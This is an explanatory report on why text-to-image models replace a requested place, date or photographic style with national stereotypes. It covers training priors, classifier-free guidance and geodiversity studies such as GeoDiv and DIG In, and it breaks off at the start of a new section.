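# When image generators replace a requested place, date or photographic style with a country's stereotype

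## How a prompt's place, date and style can lose to learned associations

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. When a prompt names a place, a date and a kind of picture, the model sometimes produces a country's most famous imagery instead. It may show pyramids when the user asked for a street in present-day Egypt, or a black-and-white picture of the 1930s when the user asked for colour. The usual explanation is that the model has learned from its training data to associate a word with certain imagery. Researchers call this a learned association, or a prior.

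The prompt "a colour photograph of an office in Cairo in 1975" specifies a place, a date and a style besides its subject, and a viewer can check each separately. The date allows typewriters and dial telephones but not a flat-screen monitor. The style rules out monochrome, sepia and paint. Place is probably the hardest to check, because plenty of offices in Cairo looked much like offices in Athens or Milan. An image with nothing visibly Egyptian in it may be faithful to the prompt, and a pyramid in the window would make the city easier to recognise without making the image more accurate.

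### Success, default, override and knowledge gap

An image succeeds if it shows an office and meets all three requests. The prompt still leaves many details open, such as who sits at the desk, how prosperous the room looks and what lies outside. A default is whatever the model draws for any attribute the prompt doesn't specify.

When a prompt leaves a detail open, a model's default can be very narrow. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts such as "a photo of a house in Egypt", covering ten kinds of object and 16 countries, with 250 images for each pairing. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99% of the Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of the British houses were brick. The same model put chairs outdoors in almost 88% of its chair pictures. The stone houses are a poor guide to Egyptian housing, but the prompts didn't specify a building material or an indoor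 setting, so the model didn't override a request.

An override is an image that shows the learned association instead of something the prompt explicitly requested and the model can otherwise draw. For the Cairo prompt, pyramids outside the window are only a default, since the prompt does not mention the view. Replacing the office with a desert and camels, or the colour with sepia, is an override because the prompt specified both the office and the colour. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the general case "contextual contradiction". In its example, models associate butterflies so strongly with flowers that a request for a butterfly in a beehive can produce an image without the hive.

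This report uses "knowledge gap" for cases where the model cannot draw the requested thing at all. *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) documents that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, failed to produce certain cultural objects that seldom appear in training sets. The paper's remedy was further training on selected images from the target culture. An override needs a different remedy because the model can already draw what was requested.

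A single bad image doesn't show whether the model could not draw what was requested or a learned association overrode the request. One way to tell is to request parts of the prompt separately, for example an office in Cairo, a colour photograph of Cairo, and a colour photograph of an office in 1975. If all of these work but the full prompt yields a sepia bazaar, an override is the better explanation. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar check. For each scene, it requested two opposite attributes in turn, starting from the same random noise, and a vision-language model judged which attribute each image showed. When the attributes were nationalities, both requests succeeded in at most 7% of cases. A missing nationality in those images therefore reveals little about stereotypes, because either the model could not draw it or the judge could not recognise it.

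VLM judges also make mistakes. Basu and colleagues tried four, and the best matched the majority answer of human annotators on 86% of 240 image-question pairs. The questions were deliberately generic, about materials, shapes and surroundings.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model is overriding a prompt or lacks the knowledge to follow it. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) uses the example of the *hangari*, a Korean earthenware jar. The name alone produced a poor likeness, and adding a description of the jar brought the image closer to the real thing. The model had evidently learned enough about shapes and materials to draw something like the jar, but had only weakly linked them to the name. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) reports an experiment that intervened inside two models. Keeping the prompt and random noise fixed, researchers switched on groups of internal units that they had tied to China,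 Japan, Italy, Germany or Ukraine, and each time the neutral picture took on a distinct national style. They concluded that the models held the cultural knowledge but failed to activate it. That seems right as far as it goes, but stereotypes also consist of recognisable national styles, so the result does not establish that either model could draw an ordinary office in any of those countries.

### From prompt to picture

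Training starts with a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web. The training program adds random noise to an image, and a neural network learns to predict that noise, using the caption as a clue. After enough repetitions, the network can reverse the process and turn noise into a picture.

A text encoder first converts the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent text or images so that similar items lie close together. The image network receives "Cairo", "1975", "office" and "colour photograph" in this form. It has no separate settings for place and date, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that each word will affect the image equally.

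Generation then begins from pure noise. At every step the network uses the embeddings to predict how much of the current picture is noise, and the program removes part of it. Dai and colleagues used 50 steps for Qwen-Image and 28 for Stable Diffusion 3. Broad layout tends to emerge before detail, so filing cabinets are hard to fit into a picture that starts out as an open horizon. Huberman and colleagues used this order by giving the model a sequence of substitute prompts, each matched to a stage of noise removal, and the images followed the original prompts much more closely. Since the model could draw those combinations when prompted in stages, at least some of the earlier failures happened because learned associations overrode the prompt, not because the model lacked the knowledge.

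In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) list the parts of Stable Diffusion: a text encoder, a U-Net that predicts the noise, and a VAE that translates between ordinary pixels and the compressed form in which the U-Net works. They compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Across these versions, the developers changed the training data and the text encoder and roughly tripled the size of the U-Net. Prompts that named a nationality or continent still produced stereotyped people, objects and backgrounds in all three. Because the pattern persisted through these changes, it is hard to attribute to any one component.

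A deployed system adds other stages around the image model. A language model may rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, a step called prompt revision. A safety checker may block the result; Stable Diffusion's compares the image's embedding with a preset list of forbidden concepts. Some systems also generate several images and keep the one with the best automatic score. A common choice is the CLIP score, which measures how close the image's embedding is to the prompt's in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) tested this last stage in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* and found that it made images fit their prompts better but also resemble each other more. When a commercial product returns pyramids, the cause could therefore be the image model or one of these other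 stages.

### Why a common pairing can outweigh a rare one

The table gives counts for an imaginary training set. Every number in it is invented.

| Caption and picture | Training images (invented) |
|---|---|
| Egypt or Cairo, with an ancient monument | 60,000 |
| Egypt or Cairo, with a modern street or building | 8,000 |
| Egypt or Cairo, office interior of any date | 400 |
| Cairo, office interior, 1970s, in colour | 4 |
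| Office interior, 1970s, no country in the caption | 20,000 |

Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error. In these counts, monuments outnumber offices by 150 to 1 among the Egyptian pictures, so a network that tends to produce sandstone whenever "Cairo" appears will do well on average. The four pictures that match the whole prompt barely affect the result. The model can still follow the prompt, because it can learn 1970s offices from pictures of other places (last row) and combine them with what it has learned about Cairo. An override happens when the imagery associated with one word is strong enough to spoil that combination.

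Real captions also name some countries far more often than others. According to *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48% of the captions that specify a location, across three large datasets and 20 kinds of object. African countries account for 3.8% and South American ones for 1.8%. But a country's frequency correlated only moderately with the variety of its pictures. Another 60,000 photographs of Egypt would do little to help a model depict an office in Cairo if most of them showed Giza.

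The content of the pictures matters as well as their number. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counts country names in the captions of one widely used dataset and finds that China is mentioned most, about 1.78 million times. Only 23% of the images whose captions contain the word "China" show a person. Neither figure measures how often a country appears with a particular decade or with offices, which is the information needed to explain the Cairo case.

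### How guidance can sharpen a lean

Most current image models also use a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence, classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the program randomly drops some captions, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt (the conditional prediction) and without one (the unconditional prediction). At each step of generation it combines the two:

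guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *w* × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

The number *w* is the guidance scale. As the survey *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out, *w* = 0 ignores the prompt, *w* = 1 gives the plain conditional model, and anything above 1 pushes the image further from what the model would draw unprompted. (Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their *w* is one less than this one.)

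The probability of an image becomes proportional to how common it is in general, multiplied by its fit to the prompt raised to the power *w*. Suppose that images with and without monuments are equally common, and that their fits to the Cairo prompt are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. At *w* = 1, monuments appear in 60% of pictures. At *w* = 4, the ratio between the two fits rises from 1.5 to 1.5⁴, or about 5.06, so monuments appear in 5.06 / 6.06, or about 84%, of pictures. At *w* = 7, they appear in about 94%. Dai and colleagues used these two higher settings, running Qwen-Image at 4.0 and Stable Diffusion 3 at 7.0.

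The arithmetic is an illustration, and the rule behind it is an approximation. Ho and Salimans note that both predictions are neural network estimates, and that the difference between them does not in general correspond to any consistent measure of fit. Still, their toy example with three classes of points on a plane shows the expected tendency, as each class moves away from the others and concentrates in a smaller region when guidance increases.

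Guidance also makes images match the words "office" and "colour" more closely, so lowering it is not a simple fix. Astolfi and colleagues found that the first increase in guidance, from 1.01 to 3, improved the match between images and prompts the most.

### Experiments on guidance

The clearest evidence comes from an artificial experiment in *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models on handwritten digits. Each digit had its own background colour in 90% or 99% of the training images, depending on the version. The researchers then asked for a digit without mentioning colour. With the same trained model, more images had the digit's usual colour at higher guidance scales. The share exceeded that of the training data at high settings and could fall below it at low ones. The digit is like Egypt in a prompt, and its usual colour is like the pyramids.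 Changing only the number of noise-removal steps also had an effect, moving the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's portraits of a lawyer between 94.9% and 98.7%.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with prompts for the faces of people in 33 occupations. In FLUX.2, the share of women shifted by an average of 15.9 percentage points across guidance scales from 1 to 5. Guidance exaggerated the real-world majority in 96.2% of tests on mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% of tests on mostly female ones. The paper attributes this difference to the unconditional prediction, which leans female, so subtracting it pushes the result towards men. If the same logic holds for places, landmarks should gain more than the 84% example suggests, because pyramids are rare among pictures in general but common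 among pictures of Egypt. None of these studies tested that.

The closest experiment on geography is again by Astolfi and colleagues. They combined 27 objects with six world regions to make 162 prompts such as "car in Africa", generated 180 images for each, and varied the guidance scale within each model. In every region, settings that improved the match to the prompt reduced the variety of the images. The experiment does test whether guidance causes geographic narrowing, but it has two large limitations. The match score was based only on whether the object was present, not on whether the region was right. Reduced variety also doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, since images can converge on something ordinary.

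*Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of making generated images more varied. In one, the model still receives a prompt such as "dog in Africa", but an extra guidance term steers the image away from "Africa". This raised average recall, the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated ones, from 0.337 to 0.391, and also improved realism. The result suggests that the region's name itself contributes to the narrow range. The gain was uneven, though, and recall in West Asia, the worst-performing region under this method, was only 0.326.

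None of these experiments measured whether image generators override a stated place, date or style. Part of the reason may be the amount of computation required. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a direct audit needs a complete generation run for every combination of prompt, guidance scale and random seed. For the Cairo prompt, a direct test would keep the wording and starting noise fixed, raise *w* from 1 to 7, and count how many pictures still show an office, in colour, in 1975.

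## Generated objects compared with photographs taken by residents

A viewer who has never seen an ordinary Egyptian house can't easily tell whether a generated one is typical. Several research groups have therefore compared generated images with photographs of the same kinds of object from many parts of the world. Most of this work relies on two collections of such photographs, GeoDE and Dollar Street, which are known as geodiverse datasets.

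### Who took the photographs

For *GeoDE* (2023), Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object where they lived. The 61,940 images are spread almost evenly across Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe. Each photograph had to be new, well lit and unfiltered, with a single object filling at least a quarter of the frame, and the researchers told the workers to avoid including people. They commissioned pictures because people who upload photographs to the web tend to choose exciting ones, whereas paid workers can be asked to photograph ordinary objects such as dustbins.

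Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs of 289 household items from 404 homes in 63 countries, grouped into four regions. According to Gapminder's *Dollar Street* page, photographers, not residents, took the pictures during a day's visit to each home, and the Swedish foundation arranged the homes by income to show how people live at every level. Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, who prepared the collection for machine learning, report in *The Dollar Street Dataset* that Gapminder made a particular effort to reach poor and isolated areas. Monthly income per adult, estimated from what the household consumes, ranges from $27 to $19,671, with a median of $685. Coverage is uneven, with 4,704 images from India and 45 from Canada.

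Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple program to identify which of the two collections a picture came from, and it was right 96.1% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the different objects the collections contain.

### Realism and diversity when a prompt names a place

In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) tested five models of the time, including versions 1.5 and 2.1 of the latent diffusion model behind Stable Diffusion. They asked for each of 27 objects in three ways: alone ("car"), in a region ("car in Africa") and in a country ("car in Nigeria"). For each object and region, they compared 180 generated images with 180 GeoDE photographs.

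The program converts every image into an embedding. It then draws a sphere around each real photograph, extending to one of that photograph's nearest real neighbours. Precision, the measure of realism, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Coverage, the measure of diversity, is the share of real photographs whose sphere contains at least one generated image.

In an invented example, each picture of a car has a score from 0 for open desert to 10 for a dense city. Five real photographs score 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9, and each has a range that extends as far as the nearest other photograph. Two models produce ten images each. Eight of Model A's images score 1.5 and two score 3.5. Two of Model B's images score 1.5, two score 6, two score 8.5 and four score 3.5.

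| Real photograph | Its range | Model A's images inside | Model B's images inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 to 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 to 10 | 0 | 2 |

Images at 3.5 fall outside every range. Model A therefore has a precision of 8/10 but a coverage of only 2/5, while Model B has a precision of 6/10 and full coverage. A model that draws only near-desert can score well on realism if a couple of real photographs look like that.

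When the prompt named only the object, Hall and colleagues found similar precision and coverage for all regions. Adding the region lowered both in four of the five models, and Africa, East Asia and West Asia tended to score below Europe and the Americas. Cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert landscapes, which are rare in GeoDE's photographs. Stoves "in West Asia" were basins of coal in one model and outdoor ovens in another. Naming a country instead of a region recovered some of the coverage, usually with little loss of precision. The cars generated for African countries included sedans, though most of the surroundings were still rural.

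One possible reason is that people mention a place in a caption mainly when the place is noteworthy, as on travel sites. Hall and colleagues searched about 14.8 million captioned images from a dataset used to train two of the models and found fewer than 50 whose captions included "car" or "bag" together with "Africa" or "Europe". Many of those images showed colourful, vibrant scenery, which fits the explanation, but the sample is far too small to settle the question.

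Most of these results concern defaults, since a prompt for a car in Africa doesn't specify the model of car or the landscape. The prompt does specify the object, but some images left it out. The researchers computed a CLIP score between each image and the object's name alone, and focused on the low end of the scores. Adding a region reduced the score in every model. Some of version 1.5's images for "bag in Africa" showed regional scenery and no bag, and low-scoring images for bags in a named country often showed its flag. Version 1.5 was the most reliable of the five models when the prompt named only an object, so these failures are unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge about the object. Instead, the place name seems to have overridden the request. A paid version of 2.1 often left out the object even without a place name, so its failures are harder to interpret. Raising the guidance scale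 did not significantly help.

CLIP scores are also regionally biased. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP correctly identified 85.8% of GeoDE's European photographs but 78.7% of its African ones, and 95% of stoves from the Americas but 67% of those from East Asia. A low score can therefore mean that CLIP recognizes that kind of stove poorly, but this bias doesn't explain why a generated picture of a bag has no bag in it.

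### How the choice of photographs changes the answer

When Hall and colleagues repeated the comparison with Dollar Street as the reference, naming the region improved the scores for Africa. They suggest that the stereotyped images matched Dollar Street's photographs better because the dataset includes more low-income homes and has no minimum object size, so more of the surroundings are visible. Low precision against GeoDE therefore means that a generated scene is unlike what GeoDE's workers photographed, not necessarily that it is false to the region.

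GeoDE's organisers chose countries partly based on where the recruiting company, Appen, already had participants. Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa supplied most of the African pictures, so the scores for "Africa" mostly reflect those three countries.

Neither collection could serve as a reference for Cairo in 1975. GeoDE's workers had to take new photographs, and Gaviria Rojas and colleagues describe Dollar Street as a snapshot of one point in time. The prompts in *DIG In* contained no date or photographic style, so the drop in scores when a prompt names a place does not measure how a model would handle a requested date or style.

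### Backgrounds and objects

A low score for a whole image could come from the object, such as a car, or from the background, such as a desert. In *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024), Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues used software to outline the object in each picture, then computed separate embeddings for the object and the background. They tested one model, version 1.5, on 24 GeoDE objects.

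Backgrounds were less realistic than objects, with an average precision of 0.481 against 0.617. Average coverage was nearly the same for both, but background coverage was twice as high for Southeast Asia, the best region, as for Africa, the worst. For objects, coverage in the best region was only 1.2 times that in the worst. Overall, the researchers reported that regional disparities were 1.7 times larger for backgrounds than for objects. In images of Africa, the model rarely generated paved streets, plain grey concrete or unremarkable buildings.

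The generated objects were stereotyped too. The researchers looked through all the cars generated "in Africa" and found that more than 90% were dirty and rusty and none was a red sedan.

The generated backgrounds for Africa still had high precision, because most were sandy and bare and a few GeoDE photographs looked similar. Some of those photographs had more than 50 generated images within their range, while photographs of kitchen floors and paved roads had none. This is the same pattern as Model A's, and it means precision is not a reliable measure of stereotyping unless coverage is reported with it.

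Sureddy and colleagues also tried "European bag" instead of "bag in Europe". Average background coverage rose from 0.383 to 0.461, and in the worst region it rose from 0.278 to 0.423, a gain of 52%. Background precision fell from 0.481 to 0.466. The researchers had suspected that the model treats "in Europe" as an instruction to show the object somewhere recognisably European. That is a fair reading of the phrase, so cobblestones behind a bag don't clearly override the request. Users can also avoid some of this scenery by rephrasing the prompt.

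### GeoDiv: sixteen countries and four newer models

Those experiments tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Basu and colleagues made the most recent large comparison. Their 160,000 GeoDiv images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, another open model. The ten objects were backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves.

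GeoDiv's scores don't depend on a reference set. Five language models drafted questions about each object, such as whether a house has a flat or sloped roof, and a sixth merged them into one list. A further set of questions covered backgrounds. A VLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the questions for the images, and the answers to each question gave a diversity score:

diversity = (e^*H* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

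Here *n* is the number of possible answers and *H* is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when every image gets the same answer and highest when the answers are evenly spread. The score runs from 0 to 1. The question about a house's main material has six possible answers. If 99% of houses are stone, as in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images of Egypt, and the rest share one other material, the score is about 0.01. If 88% are brick and the rest share one other material, the score is about 0.09.

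A diversity score of 1 would require equal numbers of houses made of stone, brick, wood, concrete, metal and glass, and no country has that mix. A higher score therefore does not always mean the images are more accurate. Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of cars in Indonesia scored 0.85, compared with 0.49 for GeoDE's photographs, but many of the generated cars were rustic or falling apart, while the photographs mostly showed ordinary mid-range cars in towns.

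The averages can also hide a strong stereotype. Across all of GeoDiv's measures, Egypt was the most diverse country, at 0.411, despite its stone houses, and India was the least, at 0.337. The answers to single questions are more informative:

- 77% of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, whereas 85% of those in the United States had a paved one.
- 57% of images of India had dense buildings in the background, compared with 17% for the United Arab Emirates.
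- Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave every stove in the UK and the US several burners, and every stove in India, Nigeria and Egypt just one.
- FLUX.1's bags were usually brown, but in China they tended to be red.

The second part of GeoDiv measures signs of wealth. The judge rated the affluence of the whole scene and the physical condition of the object, each from 1 to 5. The two scores can differ. A dusty luxury sports car in Egypt, for example, scored 5 for affluence and 2 for condition. India, Nigeria and Colombia scored lowest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for condition. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK scored highest, averaging 3.53 and 4.30. The judge's affluence ratings agreed fairly well with those of residents in 14 of the countries, but Nigeria was not among them.

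Real incomes also differ between these countries, so a gap in average affluence is not in itself an error. The differences between models are more informative, because all four received the same prompts. Houses in Nigeria averaged 1.74 for affluence in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 2.18 in version 3 and 4.15 in FLUX.1. The oldest model drew run-down rural houses, while FLUX.1 drew large houses with lawns and porches, much like the ones it drew for the US, the UK and India. FLUX.1 had largely replaced one narrow picture with another, though the cars it drew in Nigeria and Egypt still tended to stand on unpaved ground. Overall diversity fell from 0.425 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.315 in FLUX.1.

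Basu and colleagues also tested whether more specific prompts would help. For India, they wrote prompts that stated different levels of affluence, and asked annotators from India to rate the results. The diversity of affluence rose from 0.56 to 0.94 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 in version 3 and from 0.52 to 0.88 in FLUX.1. The models could evidently draw a wider range of Indian scenes when asked, so the narrow results were defaults, at least for affluence.

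### GeoDiv's images beside real photographs

GeoDiv doesn't need a reference set, but Basu and colleagues also applied its questions to the photographs in GeoDE. The photographs scored higher than the generated images for diversity of objects (0.60 against 0.44), backgrounds (0.42 against 0.31) and object condition (0.61 against an average of 0.34 for the models). They scored only slightly higher for diversity of affluence, so this comparison is weak evidence that the models show an unusually narrow range of wealth.

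The clearest contrast is in where the objects are. This table gives the percentage of pictures set outdoors.

| Object | GeoDE | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 4 | 96 | 90 | 87 | 65 |
| Chair | 12 | 99 | 89 | 88 | 16 |
| Cooking pot | 4 | 99 | 73 | 89 | 43 |
| Stove | 7 | 84 | 33 | 42 | 12 |

All of GeoDiv's prompts named a country, so the table alone can't show whether the country's name made the objects appear outdoors. Hall and colleagues tested older models with and without a region in the prompt, and found that adding one shifted bags and dogs to outdoor settings. An outdoor setting gives a model more ways to show the requested location.

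Real photographs often don't show obvious signs of local culture. In a further test, the judge rated how strongly each picture displayed local culture, from 1 for globally generic to 5 for deeply traditional. Basu and colleagues used only countries where its ratings agreed at least moderately with those of residents. GeoDE's photographs averaged 1.87, compared with 3.28 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 2.79 for version 3 and 2.66 for FLUX.1. By this measure, the generated pictures looked more typical of each country than photographs taken by residents. The judge agreed with residents much less on local culture than on affluence, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the result is consistent with the example of the office in Cairo that could as well be in Athens.

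Some countries have few or no photographs for comparison. The GeoDE images used here include none from India or the United States, so India's last place in the diversity ranking can't be checked against photographs. Only 20 of the images show houses in Egypt, too few to estimate how common stone houses are there.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In a smaller test with four countries and three objects, Basu and colleagues reworded prompts such as "a photo of a house in Egypt" to "a house located in Egypt". Stable Diffusion 2.1's diversity scores stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.80), but the order of FLUX.1's changed considerably (0.45). Every prompt in the main study asked for a photo and none gave a date, so a vintage car in these images is a default, though it might be an error if the prompt had asked for present-day Jakarta.

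### Guidance towards more varied images

Askari Hemmat and colleagues tried to correct the narrowness during generation by steering images away from a region's name and by using a method they developed, contextualised Vendi score guidance. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set contains from the similarity between every pair. For two images with similarity *s*, the score is the exponential of the entropy of the values (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two identical images score 1, two completely dissimilar images score 2, and a pair with a similarity of 0.8 scores about 1.38.

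The method keeps every image it has already made for a prompt. At every fifth step of noise removal, it adjusts the new image to raise the Vendi score of that collection, which makes it differ from the earlier images. At the same time, the "contextualised" part of the method brings the new image closer to two real photographs of the object by lowering the Vendi score of the image and those photographs together.

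The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. Measured against GeoDE, average F1 rose from 0.364 to 0.455, and F1 in Africa, the worst region, rose from 0.322 to 0.444. Measured against Dollar Street, the average rose less, from 0.448 to 0.497.

Much of the improvement came from the real photographs. F1 against GeoDE reached 0.446 with those alone and no push for variety. Photographs from the requested region worked only slightly better than ones picked from any region. The examples came from the same dataset used for scoring, so some of the gain may reflect how GeoDE frames objects rather than greater fidelity to Africa or Asia. The paper notes that a stronger pull could shift the camera angle of generated cars towards that of the reference photographs.

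Askari Hemmat and colleagues tested a single latent diffusion model and relied on automatic scores. They acknowledge that a human evaluation is still necessary and that harmful depictions may remain. When the method encouraged variety without using the real photographs, average recall against GeoDE rose from 0.337 to 0.470, but precision fell from 0.413 to 0.349 and the CLIP score from 0.242 to 0.180. Objects took on unrealistic shapes and colours, and some pictures turned into black-and-white photographs. This didn't contradict the prompts, which specified only an object and a region, but encouraging variety in the same way could easily override a request for colour.

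## "Traditional" and "modern" prompts for six countries

The comparisons with residents' photographs varied the place in the prompt but never the period. Seo, Choi and colleagues varied both in *Exposing Blindspots* (2025). They chose China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and 36 subjects ranging from houses and staple foods to soldiers, students and religious rituals. For a house in Kenya, the three prompts were:

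- "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic."
- "Modern house in Kenya, photorealistic."
- "House in Kenya, photorealistic."

Across all the countries and subjects, this makes 648 prompts. Another set named no country. The researchers gave the prompts to five open models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. They kept each model's settings fixed throughout.

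Every prompt asked for a photorealistic image, so the experiment varies place and era but not style. "Traditional" and "modern" are also vague. A modern house could be a concrete villa from the 1930s or a building finished last year, and neither word specifies a date that a viewer could use to check the cars or telephones. Most experiments that do specify dates leave out the country.

### Measuring how traditional an image looks

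Seo and colleagues converted each image into a CLIP embedding and compared it with two reference points, or anchors, one for traditional imagery and one for modern imagery. They used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when both point in the same direction. The score is a simple difference:

score = cos(image, traditional anchor) − cos(image, modern anchor)

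The score is positive when the image is closer to the traditional anchor and negative when it is closer to the modern one.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the traditional anchor is (1, 0) and the modern anchor is (0, 1). An image at (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 with the traditional anchor and 4/5 = 0.8 with the modern one. Its score is −0.2, which leans modern. An image at (4, 3) scores +0.2.

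The real differences were much smaller. Stable Diffusion's images of the United States had an average similarity of 0.73 to the traditional anchor and 0.79 to the modern one, for a score of −0.06. Its images of India averaged 0.84 and 0.81, for a score of +0.03.

The paper doesn't specify which images or words define the anchors. Similarities of around 0.8 suggest that they are averages of image embeddings, because CLIP's similarity between a picture and a matching caption is usually far lower. The most likely source is the models' own "traditional" and "modern" pictures. If so, the score compares an image with what the models draw for those two words rather than with real houses or clothes. A model that drew a thatched hut for every "modern house in Kenya" would shift the modern anchor towards thatched huts.

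### Which countries leaned traditional

The table gives the average score for each country and model.

| Country in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | HiDream | Qwen-Image | NextStep-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| United States | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| China | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| India | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
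| Kenya | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Korea | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Nigeria | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Seo and colleagues used a permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times to see how often chance produces a lean as large as the one observed. The United States and the prompts without a country leaned modern in all five models. Kenya leaned traditional only in FLUX.1. For China, India, Korea and Nigeria, the results were mixed and no lean was statistically significant. India's average was positive in every model, so a larger test may be worthwhile.

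These averages are little evidence that image models generally make non-Western countries look traditional. The United States is the exception. In every model, its images were less similar to the traditional anchor than any other country's, at 0.73 to 0.78. In most models, they were no closer to the modern anchor than other countries' images.

The anchors could be part of the reason. If each one averages pictures from all six countries, five of which are in Asia or Africa, the traditional anchor mostly reflects Asian and African imagery. A faithful picture of an old clapboard farmhouse in Vermont would then get a low score for tradition.

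Scores also depended heavily on the subject of the picture. Clothing and sport scored as modern whichever country the prompt named. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals scored as traditional for most countries, but often as modern for the United States and for prompts that named no country. The houses are reminiscent of Stable Diffusion's stone houses in Egypt, although the prompt for those didn't mention an era.

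### Did the models obey "modern"?

*Exposing Blindspots* does not show whether the models followed the word "modern" less often for some countries than for others. The formula for a country's average includes every image with that country's label, so the averages probably pool the traditional, modern and unspecified prompts. The paper's heading for these results makes this less clear, because it refers to prompts without a country while the results cover all six countries. If the averages instead cover only the prompts without an era, they measure what the models produce by default.

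Two invented countries show how much an average can hide. Both have the same average as FLUX.1's images of Kenya.

| Prompt | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| No era | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Modern | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.04 |

In country A, the model draws clearly modern pictures when the prompt asks for them. In country B, the word "modern" barely changes the pictures, which still lean traditional. A user would complain only about country B. Similarly, China's near-zero averages could come from a model that follows both words well or from one that ignores both.

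Even separate scores for each prompt wouldn't establish an override, because Seo and colleagues didn't test whether the models could draw a recognisably modern Kenyan house under any wording. A failure could also be a knowledge gap. They released all the images and prompts, so other researchers could show the "modern" pictures to people from each country, without the prompts, and ask which ones look modern.

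The paper's illustrations come closer to showing a stereotype replace what the prompt requested. They include images of Nigeria with safari scenery, Kenya with stereotyped wildlife, China with Japanese features and Korea with the wrong kind of dress. The researchers picked these examples from the output of FLUX.1 and HiDream and don't report how common such images were.

### Countries that look alike

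The second measurement is how closely one country's images resemble another's. For each model, a program reduced the CLIP embeddings to two dimensions and grouped similar images into clusters. This gives each country a list of shares, such as 60% of its images in the first cluster, 30% in the second and 10% in the third.

To compare two countries, Seo and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity *C* of their lists and the Jensen–Shannon divergence *D*, a measure of difference that is zero when the lists are identical. They combined the two in a harmonic mean, which is high only when both parts are high:

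closeness = 2 × *C* × (1 − *D*) / (*C* + 1 − *D*)

The list above has shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A country with shares of 50%, 40% and 10% has a closeness of 0.99 to it. A country with the list's shares reversed, at 10%, 30% and 60%, has a closeness of about 0.58 (using natural logarithms for *D*).

Averaged over the five models, the closest pair was the United States and the prompts that named no country, at 0.892. China and Korea followed at 0.888, then Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.844 to 0.931 for the first pair, 0.835 to 0.932 for the second), so the order of these pairs is uncertain. India's images were often closest to those for the United States or for prompts that named no country.

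The paper reports figures only for the three closest pairs, so it is hard to tell how close 0.892 is. Every set of images contains the same 36 subjects, and plates of food probably fall into similar clusters wherever the food comes from. Two dimensions also leave out much of the detail that separates a Korean street from a Chinese one.

In the researchers' sample images from FLUX.1 and HiDream, a bride and groom, a chef and a farmer each look almost the same whether the prompt names the United States or no country. This American default suggests why a user outside the United States would need to name a country, and so risk getting its stereotypes.

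### Five edits in a row

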